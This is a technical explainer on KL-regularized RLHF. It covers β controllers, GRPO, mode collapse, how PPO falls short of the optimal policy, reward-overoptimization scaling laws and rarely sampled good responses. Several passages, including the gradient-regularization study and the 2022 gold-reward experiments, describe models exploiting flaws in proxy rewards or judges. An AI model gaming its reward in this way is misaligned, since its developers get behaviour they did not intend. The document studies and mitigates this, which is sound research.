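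A developer can also choose how far the policy should move and let β adjust. Ziegler and colleagues used a controller of this kind in 2019. The RLHF Book's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a set of lecture slides, gives its rule. After each update, it computes

error = (KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2,

and multiplies β by 1 + k·error, where k is a small constant. If k = 0.1 and the KL is twice the target, β grows by 2% per update and doubles after about 35 updates. When the KL is too small, β shrinks in the same way. The slides note that open-instruct, the Allen Institute for AI's training code, now uses a static β of 0.05, and that Hugging Face's TRL library dropped its adaptive controller in a rewrite.

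A target KL removes the dependence on reward units, because rescaling the rewards doesn't change which policy is best within a KL limit. In the running example, a limit of 0.394 nats gives β = 0.5 when a correct answer earns 1 and β = 5 when it earns 10, and the policy is the same in both cases. This helps when a developer replaces the reward model, because the new model's scores may have a different spread.

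KL budgets work poorly when the reward has a low ceiling. In the running example, the posterior's KL cannot exceed 0.916 nats, the limit at which the policy is always correct. If the target is 1.1 nats, the controller keeps cutting β to reach it, and the penalty shrinks toward zero. Any always-correct policy at 1.1 nats must distort the 3:1 ratio of A to B, for example by answering A almost every time. On easy prompts, a generous budget therefore permits or even encourages a loss of diversity that brings no reward.

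### GRPO gives each prompt its own coefficient

GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and normalizes their rewards by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, s, but it doesn't divide the KL penalty by s. For that prompt, the update therefore follows the gradient of E[r]/s − β·KL, with s held fixed. This gradient points in the same direction as that of E[r] − β·s·KL, so the effective penalty coefficient is β·s.

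*Target Policy Optimization*, which also standardizes scores, explains why. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 rank three responses the same way as rewards of 100, 0 and −100, but exponentiating the second set gives a nearly deterministic target. Standardization makes the two sets identical, so the meaning of β doesn't depend on the units of the reward. However, it also hides even large differences in stakes between prompts. If the responses to one prompt differ in reward by 0.01 because of noise in the reward model, standardization inflates that noise to the size of a real difference in quality.

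When rewards are Gaussian, tilting shifts their mean but leaves their standard deviation at σ. With large groups, the policy therefore settles exactly at the posterior for β·σ, whose KL is 1/(2β²) on every prompt. Because GRPO gives every prompt the same KL, its average reward is lower than that of a single β with the same average KL, as in the earlier example with two prompts.

With a 0/1 reward and a large group, s is √(p(1−p)), where p is the policy's current success rate. It is 0.5 when half the answers are correct, 0.3 at 90% and 0.1 at 99%, so the penalty weakens as the success rate rises above 50%. *Target Policy Optimization* shows that GRPO gives a prompt with one correct answer a weight of √(p/(1−p)), which is the ordinary policy-gradient weight p divided by s. At p = 0.1, the weight is 0.33 instead of 0.1.

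The group size limits how far the effective coefficient can fall. The smallest nonzero s occurs when one answer's reward differs from the rest, and is 0.242 in a group of 16. In the running example with β = 0.5, the effective coefficient near perfect accuracy is then about 0.12, so the policy settles where W has a probability of about 0.04%, compared with 16.9% under the posterior for the stated β. The ratio of A to B stays at 3:1. This calculation assumes an exact gradient for the KL term, which GRPO's usual implementation doesn't provide. When all the answers in a group get the same reward, only the penalty acts, pulling the policy back toward π0.

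Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant, still subtracts the group average but doesn't divide by s. Each prompt then has the β that the developer set, and the target is the ordinary posterior again. The target also depends on the units of the reward again, so a coefficient that worked in GRPO will generally define a different target in Dr. GRPO. This difference disappears when β is zero, because the effective coefficient is then zero in both methods.

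### Is the exact optimum already deterministic?

Given the multipliers in the table, a developer might not want training to reach π*. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) argues that the objective itself is largely responsible for the loss of variety after RL. Suppose π0 gives two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, which the paper describes as a commonly used value, the optimum makes the better response about 2.7 × 10^43 times more likely than the other.

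*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL-regularized policy can't collapse to a deterministic one, because π* gives a nonzero probability to every response that π0 can produce. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, since a response with a probability of 10^-43 is possible but will never be sampled in practice.

For learned rewards, the argument of GX-Chen and colleagues holds up well. By the Gaussian formula with σ = 1, the posterior would lie 200 nats from π0 for β = 0.05 and 1,250 nats away for β = 0.02. But a policy's KL can't exceed the average of −log π0(y) over its own responses, which is about 48 nats for 48-token summaries with about one nat per token under π0. When the formula gives a KL above this limit, the Gaussian approximation fails, and the real posterior puts nearly all of its probability on the few highest-scoring responses. The summarization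 runs ended at 14 to 19 nats and so kept much more variety than that posterior would. For short answers scored by a reward model with σ near 1, stopping short of the optimum therefore probably helps preserve diversity. The argument is weaker for long responses, which have a higher KL limit, and for reward models whose scores vary little within a prompt.

With 0/1 rewards, the posterior approaches π0 restricted to correct answers as β shrinks, so it does not become deterministic. GX-Chen and colleagues still consider this target collapsed when π0 strongly favours one correct answer, because KL-regularized training never raises the probability of a rare correct answer relative to a common one. The lack of variety then comes from π0 rather than β, so stopping training early preserves some wrong answers but does not improve the balance among correct ones.

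A test of the formula used a policy with only 100 possible outputs, where training can get close to the exact solution. One output had a reward of 0.75, and another, less likely under the reference policy, had a reward of 1. The formula predicts that the optimum switches from the first to the second as β falls below 0.132, and the trained policy made the switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

Their language-model experiment is harder to reconcile with their explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either answer in the correct format. Across a range of β and random seeds, all but one run ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. But with equal rewards, the exact optimum keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s at every β. Runs that settled on 2 therefore can't have reached that optimum,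 and runs that settled on 1 could have reached it only if the base model almost never produced a 2. This is better evidence that training drifts away from the posterior than that the posterior itself has collapsed.

Their remedy, MARA, changes the target by raising the reward of less likely good answers. It takes the sampled responses above a quality threshold and picks the one most likely under π0 as an anchor. Each other good response y gets the anchor's reward plus β·log(π0(anchor)/π0(y)), which offsets the anchor's higher probability under π0. In the running example at β = 0.5, B's reward rises from 1 to 1.55, and the new optimum is 11.9% W, 44.0% A and 44.0% B. Under the original reward this policy lies below the frontier, because the extra variety raises its KL divergence from π0 to 0.63 nats, while a posterior reaches the same success rate with 0.50.

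MARA produced nearly equal numbers of 1s and 2s in many runs. On open-ended questions with a learned reward, the gains were smaller. Scored by a reward model not used in training, Qwen3-1.7B got 1.32 after GRPO and 1.45 to 1.60 after MARA, with standard errors of about 0.1. The number of distinct answers rose, but the responses were no more semantically diverse than after GRPO and less diverse than the untrained model's.

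*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) instead attributes the loss of diversity in GRPO to the reverse KL itself, which has a reputation for settling on one peak of a distribution with several. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li et al., 2026) likewise treats the divergence as a neglected key to diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues respond to this general intuition by arguing that it comes from fitting simple distributions, such as a single bell curve, to complicated ones, and that a flexible model that fully minimizes the reverse KL matches every peak. They are right about the optimum, but their argument doesn't cover what happens during training. Their own 1-or-2 experiment suggests that training with a finite number of samples can lose a peak that the target contains.

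*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes mode collapse to the reward term, arguing that the KL penalty only opposes the reward term's pressure and needs careful tuning. Its alternative divides each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of producing it, so that without a penalty the policy produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. In the running example, the policy would produce A and B half the time each and never produce W. *SAGE* keeps the penalty, because removing it can let models exploit flaws in the reward, but reshapes the reference policy to favour less common lines of reasoning where the model is uncertain.

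## PPO and the points where its optimization stops

Most of the RLHF runs in the earlier sections used proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO improves the policy in many small steps rather than computing π*, and the run ends when the developer's budget runs out or a stopping rule is met. How close the policy is to π* by then depends on what each step achieves.

### One iteration

Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, give complete pseudocode for PPO in RLHF, along with the settings of their own runs. They trained models of about 1 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and to reply in dialogues, with β = 0.05. One iteration goes as follows:

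1. The current policy writes responses to 192 prompts.
2. A reward model scores each response. The program deducts a fixed amount from any response that ran into the length limit.
3. At every token, the program subtracts β times the log ratio of the token's probability under the policy to its probability under π0. On average, the deductions over a whole response add up to the KL penalty.
4. A value model, usually a small extra output on the policy network, predicts the remaining reward at each position. The program uses these predictions to estimate each token's advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than the value model expected before that token.
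5. Gradient steps raise the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lower the rest. A clip limits how much each token's probability can gain from the batch. The program goes through the batch four times and then discards it.

A run used 75,000 responses over about 390 iterations and 1,560 gradient steps, while the learning rate fell linearly from 1.41 × 10^-5. Ziegler and colleagues used 27 times as many responses and still did not reach the optimum.

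The deduction in step 2 changes the reward, so π* for a run with this deduction is the posterior for the adjusted reward. The other steps don't change π*, but they affect whether the policy reaches it.

### What each step leaves undone

Suppose first that every iteration solved its own problem exactly. Let π_k be the policy at the start of iteration k, and let the iteration maximize

E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π0) − c·KL(π‖π_k),

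where c sets the strength of the pull toward the last policy. With α = β/(β + c), the solution is proportional to π*^α · π_k^(1−α). Each iteration therefore closes a fraction α of the remaining gap in log odds between the policy and π*. In the running example, with β = 0.5 and α = 0.05, about ten iterations reach the "part of the way" policy, which answers W 40% of the time. After 60 iterations W is at 18.2%, against 16.9% under the posterior. Staying close to the last policy slows the run but does not move its endpoint.

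Real PPO iterations stop far from their exact solutions. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves a reward guarantee for a simplified algorithm, PPO-Lite, if the policy after each iteration is within a tiny KL distance of that iteration's exact solution. The permitted distance shrinks with the square of the planned number of iterations. For 400 iterations, it is about 1.4 × 10^-8 nats divided by a constant that depends on the starting policy. This condition is sufficient and may not be necessary, but four gradient steps on 192 responses fall far short of meeting it.

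Training can also be slow because developers keep the learning rate small and the objective can be nearly flat. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied policy gradients in the limit of very small steps. They proved that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the reward model's scores over the initial policy's own responses. Cutting V by a factor of 1,000 raises this lower bound tenfold. A policy can therefore learn very slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model if that reward model gives all the likely responses similar scores. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a proxy reward sometimes gave better results than training on the true reward, because the proxy's scores for the responses were more spread out. Separately, learning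 can stall when good responses are so rare that the policy hardly ever samples one.

The value model adds its own error. The advantage estimate sums the value model's prediction errors at later tokens, weighting an error k tokens ahead by 0.95^k in the settings of Brown and colleagues. The reward model's score arrives only at the end of the response, so it enters the estimate with a weight of about 8% for a token 50 positions before the end and 0.6% for a token 100 positions before the end. Early tokens therefore depend almost entirely on the value model to pass the credit back. *VinePPO* (2024) reports that value networks are often inaccurate and bias the advantages. It replaces them by sampling extra continuations from intermediate points of a response and averaging their rewards. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) shows, for reinforcement learning in general, that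 the error in the advantages determines how far a KL-regularized update falls short of the best one.

A decay factor of 1 removes the bias but makes the estimates noisier. Ahmadian and colleagues found that 1 worked best, while Brown and colleagues later found 0.95 close to the best setting for their own method.

All prompts share one network, so an update that helps on one prompt changes the policy on the others. In the time bound of Razin and colleagues, progress on any single prompt therefore depends on the average score variance over the whole training set. The network may also be unable to represent π* on every prompt at once. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) shows that exact RLHF then reaches only the best policy the network can represent. Which policy is best depends on the loss. Zhang (2026) points out in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* that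 the policy with the smallest KL(π‖π*) optimizes the regularized objective, whereas fitting the log probabilities by least squares can give a different policy.

### Clipping limits the step and not the distance

The clip in step 5 applies to the ratio of a token's new probability to its probability under the policy that generated the batch. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objective for each token as the smaller of ratio × advantage and clipped ratio × advantage, where the clip keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20%.

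The textbook calls the KL penalty "the trust region of RLHF", which can blur its difference from the clip. The penalty measures drift from π0, whereas the clip measures drift from the last policy and so resets at every iteration. If each response in the running example is a single token and every iteration runs right up to the clip, the share of correct answers goes from 0.4 to 0.48, 0.576, 0.691 and 0.829. After four iterations W is at 17.1%, almost exactly the posterior's 16.9%, and a fifth would take it to 0.5%. The clip allows the fifth iteration just as it allowed the fourth. The penalty removes the incentive to move past π*, because there the penalized reward r − β·log(π/π0) is the same for every response, so every advantage is zero.

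The clip limits longer responses even less. If each token in a 50-token response becomes 20% more likely in a single iteration, the whole response becomes about 9,000 times more likely.

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that requiring the policy to stay near both π0 and the last policy is too restrictive, because the region close to both shrinks as training moves the two apart. They instead used a weighted pair of KL penalties, one toward π0 and one toward the last policy, and compared two versions with standard PPO on a helpfulness task. On 1,000 test prompts, mean reward was 9.070 for PPO, 9.522 for the version without clipping and 9.581 for the version with it. A language model judge preferred these two versions to PPO 58.5% and 60.4% of the time, respectively.

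These scores alone don't show that PPO fell short of the frontier, because splitting a fixed penalty between two anchors weakens the pull toward π0. If α is the share of the penalty that goes to π0, repeated exact updates end at the posterior for αβ instead of β, which has a higher reward even without better optimization. The reward–KL curves are better evidence. Both versions lie above PPO, and the gap widens as KL grows. Since no policy can lie above the frontier, PPO must have been below it. In the exact calculation above, a pull toward the last policy changes how fast the updates converge but not where they end, so PPO's lower reward at a given KL probably comes from inexact updates.

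Long agent tasks usually require asynchronous training, in which the anchor for the clip is out of date. Some machines write responses with an old checkpoint while others update the weights, and the software that generates text assigns slightly different probabilities than the training software even at identical weights. Zhang notes that the ratios grow more extreme as the checkpoint ages, and that clipping them then biases the update. Zhang's alternative measures the KL penalty from the policy that wrote the data and fits the log ratio directly, so there is no ratio to clip. Each step then has its own target, the sampling policy tilted by exp(r/β).

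Some RLHF programs also clip the log ratio inside the KL estimate, which is separate from PPO's clipping. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) shows that clipping the log ratio reduces sampling noise but changes the objective, and that more data does not remove the resulting mismatch.

### Stopping early as an implicit penalty

A developer can also set β to zero and rely on stopping in time. In the idealized, exact version of the iteration, the only remaining penalty is for moving away from the last policy, and each iteration multiplies the policy by exp(r/c) and renormalizes. After K iterations the policy is proportional to π0·exp(K·r/c), which is the tilted posterior for β = c/K. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) makes the same comparison. With c = 5, stopping after ten iterations gives the running example's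 posterior for β = 0.5, and stopping after twenty gives the one for β = 0.25.

The equivalence depends on measuring steps by the change in the distribution, as natural-gradient methods do. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* states the matching result that, for weak tilts, the regularized optimum is approximately one natural-gradient step from π0 with learning rate 1/β. Ordinary gradient methods measure steps by the change in the weights, and they favour responses that are already likely.

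In the running example, the policy is a softmax over three adjustable scores, one per response, and training follows the exact gradient of expected reward in tiny steps with no penalty. A and B earn the same reward, but A gains faster because the policy samples it more often. By the time W has fallen to 16.9%, the ratio of A to B has risen from 3:1 to about 6.2:1. The policy's KL from π0 is then 0.425 nats, while the posterior gets the same reward with 0.394. With the penalty at β = 0.5, continued training would bring the ratio back to 3:1, because the penalized gradient vanishes only at π*, but stopping early would leave the ratio distorted.

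Developers usually stop PPO after a fixed number of steps, at a KL limit, or when a score on held-out prompts stops improving. Only the held-out score measures quality, and it has to come from a more reliable judge than the reward model.

### The gold reward experiments of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as optimization proceeds. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, with 10% held out for testing. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels and optimized policies against the proxies, using either PPO or best-of-N. Most of the policies had 1.2 billion parameters, and all were GPT-3 models fine-tuned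 on human demonstrations before this optimization.

The gold reward rose and then fell. With d for the square root of KL(π‖π0), the gain in gold reward closely followed

- d·(a − b·d) for best-of-N, and
- d·(a − b·log d) for PPO,

where a and b are constants for each reward model. They chose the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The PPO formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot hold near the start of training, as they acknowledge.

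PPO's peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the derivative is zero. Because a was nearly the same for all reward models and b shrank as the reward model grew, a larger reward model moves the peak to a larger KL. Policy size mattered much less, with policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaking at almost the same KL against the same reward model. A KL limit that works for one policy may therefore suit a bigger one, but a new reward model needs a new limit.

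PPO used far more KL than best-of-N to reach the same reward. The KL of best-of-N grows roughly with log N, while PPO's, without a KL penalty, grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues noted that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL without increasing reward, and concluded that KL is a poor way to compare the amount of optimization across methods. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached a higher peak gold reward.

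They then varied the KL coefficient β, with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL, adding a penalty raised the proxy reward, but the gold reward was the same for every coefficient. The penalty made the gold reward level off earlier on the same curve, which they compared to early stopping. Since it only widened the gap between proxy and gold, they set β to zero in all their other experiments. They warned that this finding might be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

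The KL penalty is "akin to early stopping" in its effect on the gold score, but not in the policy it produces. At equal KL, the runs without a penalty had a lower proxy reward than the penalized runs, so their policies cannot have been on the frontier of proxy reward against KL, where the tilted posteriors lie. In a footnote, Gao and colleagues used the equivalence to extend the Bayesian reading of RLHF to their unpenalized runs. Given the gold scores, it may be reasonable to treat the two kinds of run alike when predicting quality, but we cannot treat the unpenalized policies as exact posteriors because their proxy scores were too low.

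They also could not explain why PPO's limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty. The limit acts as an implicit penalty on drift from a recent policy, which slows the drift from π0. One possibility is that, under an explicit penalty, the policy gains more proxy reward per unit of KL, including reward the proxy gives by mistake.

### What later work confirmed and changed

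*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in DPO and similar methods, and the PPO formula fit it with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. The paper used GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold reward.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) is more informative about the posterior because it doesn't use PPO. It reweighted samples from the reference policy to approximate π*, so the usual training failures could not affect the result. The largest achievable gain in gold reward grew with √(log M), where M is the number of human-style comparisons used to train the reward model. Best-of-N gave the same pattern. The reward model's data therefore limits the quality of the exact posterior as well as that of imperfectly trained policies.

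*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, repeats the finding that PPO uses much more KL than best-of-N. But it contradicts Gao and colleagues' claim that the penalty does not improve gold reward, stating that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL, though training may take more steps.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) does not test the 2022 claim, though it can look like a second contradiction of it. The claim was about policies at the same KL, and the paper's PPO runs ended at very different distances from π0. On an ordinary proxy reward, PPO with a penalty reached a performance score of 40.2 at a KL of 9.2, while PPO without one reached only 7.2 at a KL of 192.6. A penalty that only stopped the run at 9 nats would produce the same result. With a reward model trained to give low scores to unfamiliar responses, the run without a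 penalty did slightly better, scoring 40.8 at a KL of 114.0, while the run with a penalty scored 36.0 at a KL of 11.6.

That result suggests that large drift is harmful mainly where the reward model is unreliable. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) supports this with a method that keeps the policy within the kinds of response the reward model saw in training. With this method, gold reward kept rising past the KL distances at which the ordinary penalty failed.

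*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) also seeks a better safeguard than limiting the policy's distance from the reference model. It adds a penalty on the size of the policy gradient, which steers training away from sharp peaks in the proxy reward. In one run, a 0.5-billion-parameter model learned arithmetic problems under a 1.5-billion-parameter judge. The gradient grew just as the model began to exploit the judge and the model's true score collapsed. The gradient penalty prevented this collapse, and it also did better than a KL penalty across the paper's experiments with learned and rule-based rewards. However, the theoretical argument assumes continuous actions, and text consists of discrete tokens.

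### An update derived from the objective

PPO's clip and its separate value loss are practical devices that do not follow from the KL-regularized objective. Brown and colleagues asked how an algorithm that does follow from it would compare. Their KL-regularised Q-learning (KLQ) works with the action value Q, the expected penalized reward after choosing a given next token. At the optimum, the policy and the action values satisfy

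Q = β·log(π/π0) + V,

where V depends only on the text so far. KLQ computes Q from the policy network and a value output in exactly this way, and trains it by least squares to match the observed returns. There is no policy loss and no clip. The policy is always the tilted posterior for its own current estimate of Q, so a better estimate of Q automatically gives a better policy.

They also proved that if every least-squares problem were solved exactly, KLQ would produce the same sequence of policies as a modified PPO that replaces the clip with a penalty on KL(π‖π_k). The penalty's strength is β(1 − α)/α, where α is the fraction of the way each update moves Q toward the new returns. This modified PPO is the idealized iteration from earlier in the section. In their experiments they set α to 1, which removes the pull toward the last policy.

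KLQ and PPO reached similar rewards on both tasks with the same amount of compute, and the reward–KL points from runs with different β were noisy but mostly overlapped. GPT-4o mini judged KLQ's responses better at every β, but that comparison used only 32 prompts per task and had wide confidence intervals. The experiments used PPO's default hyperparameters, which may have hurt KLQ's results, and each run took only about five hours on four GPUs.

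The parity suggests that the clip and the separate policy loss do little harm to PPO at this scale, but it does not show that PPO is near π*. For a one-token response, the observed return is the reward, so one exact KLQ update at α = 1 would reach π*. In practice, KLQ improved gradually over hundreds of iterations, at about PPO's pace. Both algorithms used the same network, number of responses and learning rate, and both started with a randomly initialized value output. These shared limits most likely explain why their curves coincide, and changing the form of the update would not remove them.

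### Far from π*, and whether that does harm

The claim that PPO stops far from π* is about optimization and concerns only the reward the run was given. The gap that Ziegler and colleagues measured, the proxy rewards of Gao and colleagues, and the curves of He and colleagues support it, as do later direct measurements against a computed frontier.

The other claim is that stopping there does harm. Whether it does depends on how the given reward, a proxy, relates to the gold reward, which measures what the developer wants. Along the exact posteriors for the proxy, the derivative of expected gold reward with respect to 1/β equals the covariance of gold and proxy reward under the current policy. Expected gold reward therefore rises while responses that score higher on the proxy also tend to be better, and peaks when the covariance falls to zero. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) derives the whole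 curve in closed form for a finite set of responses.

In the earlier version of the running example, where the reward model overrates B, the gold reward peaks near β = 1.1. A developer who set β = 0.5 would get a better model from a run that stopped near β = 1.1 than from one that converged.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) applies the identity from the first section to this situation, measuring how far each policy falls short of the posterior for the gold reward. In its example, on the gold objective at β = 0.5, the exact posterior for the proxy falls short by 0.80, the policy at the peak by 0.27, and the untrained reference policy by 0.24. Reaching the proxy posterior, which is the intended target, is much worse here than not training at all. The policy at the peak has the highest gold reward, but it also does slightly worse than the reference because the objective penalizes its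 drift.

Stopping early can also mean missing out on true reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested, in several kinds of simulated environment, a stopping rule meant to halt training before true reward fell. The rule stopped too soon and missed out on some true reward, although the potential gain from early stopping was larger in environments where overoptimization was worse. When a reliable check scores the final answer, the proxy and gold rewards are the same, so the further short of π* training stops, the more correct answers it loses.

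## Good responses that are too rare to be reinforced

Training can also fall short of π* because a policy gradient learns only from responses sampled from the policy. If π0 almost never produces a good response, a run may end without sampling it, even when the posterior would give it nearly all the probability.

### One response in a million

Suppose one response to a prompt has a reward of 1, all the others have a reward of 0, and π0 gives the good one a probability of 10^-6. At β = 0.05, its tilt factor is exp(20), so its weight is about 485, while the others have a combined weight of almost exactly 1. Z is therefore about 486, and the posterior probability of the good response is about 485/486, the 99.8% mentioned earlier.

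A developer who draws 100,000 responses from π0 has a 9.5% chance of seeing the good response. If it doesn't appear, every reward in the sample is 0, as it would be on a prompt with no right answer. REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient, raises the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its reward, so it leaves the policy unchanged. The KL penalty has no effect either, because the policy still equals π0. GRPO's update is also zero, because every reward equals the group's average.

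Real runs draw far fewer responses per prompt. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems. Each of the 200 steps used 512 problems with 16 responses to each, or about 34 responses per problem over the whole run. A correct answer needs a probability of about 2% to have an even chance of appearing among 34 responses. The posterior at β = 0.05 needs only the earlier threshold of about two in a billion to be right half the time. If the probability falls between these two values, which differ by a factor of about ten million, the posterior would usually solve the problem, but training would probably never sample a correct answer to it.

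### How many draws reweighting needs

Importance sampling estimates averages under one distribution by reweighting samples from another, as in the earlier method for estimating the frontier. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that in fairly general settings about exp(KL(target‖source)) samples are necessary and sufficient. Here the target is π* and the source is π0. KL(π*‖π0) is 13.77 nats, which gives about 958,000 samples, close to the million draws needed on average for one success.

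The threshold is approximate. The precise bounds, which *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates, apply to sample sizes larger or smaller than the threshold by some factor, and the estimate improves gradually as the sample grows past it. In the example, ten million draws contain the good response about ten times, which gives a standard error of about 32% on Z. Reducing that to 10% takes 100 million draws.

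*Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that below the threshold, the estimate of Z is usually too low because the samples that carry most of the weight have not appeared yet. With 100,000 draws, the estimate is 1 about nine times out of ten. When the good response appears, the estimate jumps to about 4,850 or more, at least ten times the true value. Without it, the frontier estimator would give a possible gain of zero on a prompt where the true gain is 0.998.

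RL can move toward the posterior over many updates, since each success makes the next one more likely. But this feedback is very weak while the good response is rare. Suppose the policy has a separate adjustable score for each response and training follows the exact gradient without a penalty. The good response's log-probability then grows at a rate roughly equal to its probability p, so 1/p falls by about 1 per step at a learning rate of 1. A good response that starts at p = 10^-6 needs about a million steps to become common.

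In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) proved a similar result for a simplified language model with one trainable linear layer on top of fixed features. If the base model writes the correct response with probability α, the number of reward checks that a variant of policy gradient needs grows in proportion to 1/α, and no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. On prompts where the base model does no better than random guessing, 1/α grows exponentially with the length of the response.

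Rewarding partial responses can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. Suppose the good response has 20 tokens and π0 gets each one right half the time when the earlier ones are right. If the reward checks only finished responses, the learner needs about a million attempts for one success, but if it checks every token, the learner needs about two attempts per token, or 40 in all. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu proved that with such process rewards the number of attempts needed grows only linearly with length. In their small experiment, responses that started with a probability near zero stayed near zero under outcome rewards and became more likely under process rewards. However, judging unfinished reasoning reliably is much harder than comparing a final answer with a known one.

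### Losing a response that was easy to find

A good response can also start out common and become rare during training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* measures this with response coverage, which for a policy π is

C(π) = the average over prompts of 1 / π(optimal responses).

For one prompt, C is the expected number of draws needed to get an optimal response, so a lower C means better coverage. Under π0, the running example has C = 2.5 and the prompt above has C = 1,000,000. Hard prompts dominate the average. If 999 prompts have C = 2.5 and one has C = 1,000,000, the average C is about 1,000.

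The base model's coverage determines how many draws best-of-N needs, because best-of-N always samples from π0. A policy gradient samples from the current policy, whose coverage can get worse during training. The paper's Theorem 2.1 describes a case with a single prompt in which coverage becomes exponentially worse. The developer will accept a reward shortfall of ε, which is at most 1/64. The last column shows how much each response's score changes at the first step, per unit of learning rate, for ε = 0.01 and no penalty.

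| Response | Reward | Probability under π0 | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/6 | +0.085 |
| Near miss | 1 − 3ε | 1/3 | +0.160 |
| Failures, about 1/ε of them | 0 | 1/2 in total | −0.002 each |

The base coverage is 6, so best-of-N would find the best response within a few tries. The policy is a tabular softmax, with one adjustable score per response, and every step follows the exact gradient, so neither interference between prompts nor sampling noise can cause the failure.

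Each step changes a response's score by its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average. The best response and the near miss have almost the same advantage, but the near miss is twice as likely, so its score rises almost twice as fast. The failures' scores hardly change because their probability is split among so many responses. They lose probability mainly because the near miss's score keeps rising, which also takes probability from the best response. Average reward rises during this phase because the near miss gains probability mostly from the failures. Once the near miss has nearly all the probability, the best response's score rises by only about 3ε times its tiny probability at each step.

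The theorem covers any KL penalty toward π0, including none, and any learning rate up to 0.2. For the policy to get within ε of the maximum reward and stay there, it must first pass through a point where its coverage is exponential in 1/√ε. With learning rate α, the run takes at least exp(1/(4√ε)) / (630·α·√ε) steps. Without a penalty, the minimum is (2/(315·α)) · exp(1/(16ε)). With α = 0.2, these formulas give:

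| ε | Draws per best response at the collapse point | Minimum steps with a penalty | Minimum steps without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 to 37 | 1 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 390 to 8,100 | 680 | 4 × 10^25 |
| 0.0001 | 10^10 to 2 × 10^11 | 6 × 10^10 | about 10^270 |

The guarantee is almost uninformative at a tolerance of 1% and becomes enormous at 0.01%. The paper also tested a version chosen to make the collapse visible, in which a near miss has a reward of 0.8 and π0 produces the best response once in 16 draws. With exact gradients, a learning rate of 1 and β ≈ 0.042, the average reward first reached 0.99 after 7,364 steps.

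### Why a weak penalty does not prevent it

A penalty strong enough to keep the policy close to π0 and preserve its coverage would leave the posterior too far from the maximum reward. Under the posterior, the odds of the near miss against the best response are 2·exp(−3ε/β). A policy within ε of the maximum reward can give the near miss a probability of at most 1/3, so these odds must be at most 1/2. This requires β ≤ 3ε/log 4, or about 2.2ε. For a tolerance of ε = 0.001, β must be at most about 0.0022.

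With such a small β, the penalty has little effect before the best response becomes too rare to recover. The penalty raises that response's score by roughly p·β·log(π0/p) per step, where p is its current probability and π0 its reference probability. If p falls to a millionth of π0, the logarithm is only about 14, while the factor p is a million times smaller. The later section on resetting the reference covers the paper's remedy, a stronger penalty measured from a recent copy of the policy.

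The posterior is still the only optimum here, and it gives the best response a probability of at least 2/3. However, a policy that always gives the near miss, and so never gives the best response, can have a KL(π‖π*) of only 1.1 nats. Its objective is then 1.1β below the optimum, which is less than 3ε and would barely show on a reward–KL plot.

### Rewards that are too similar

In both examples the gradient is tiny because nearly all the sampled responses earn the same reward. The gradient of expected reward is the covariance between a response's reward and the gradient of its log-probability, so it approaches zero as the variance of the sampled rewards does. In the one-in-a-million example, that variance is 10^-6.

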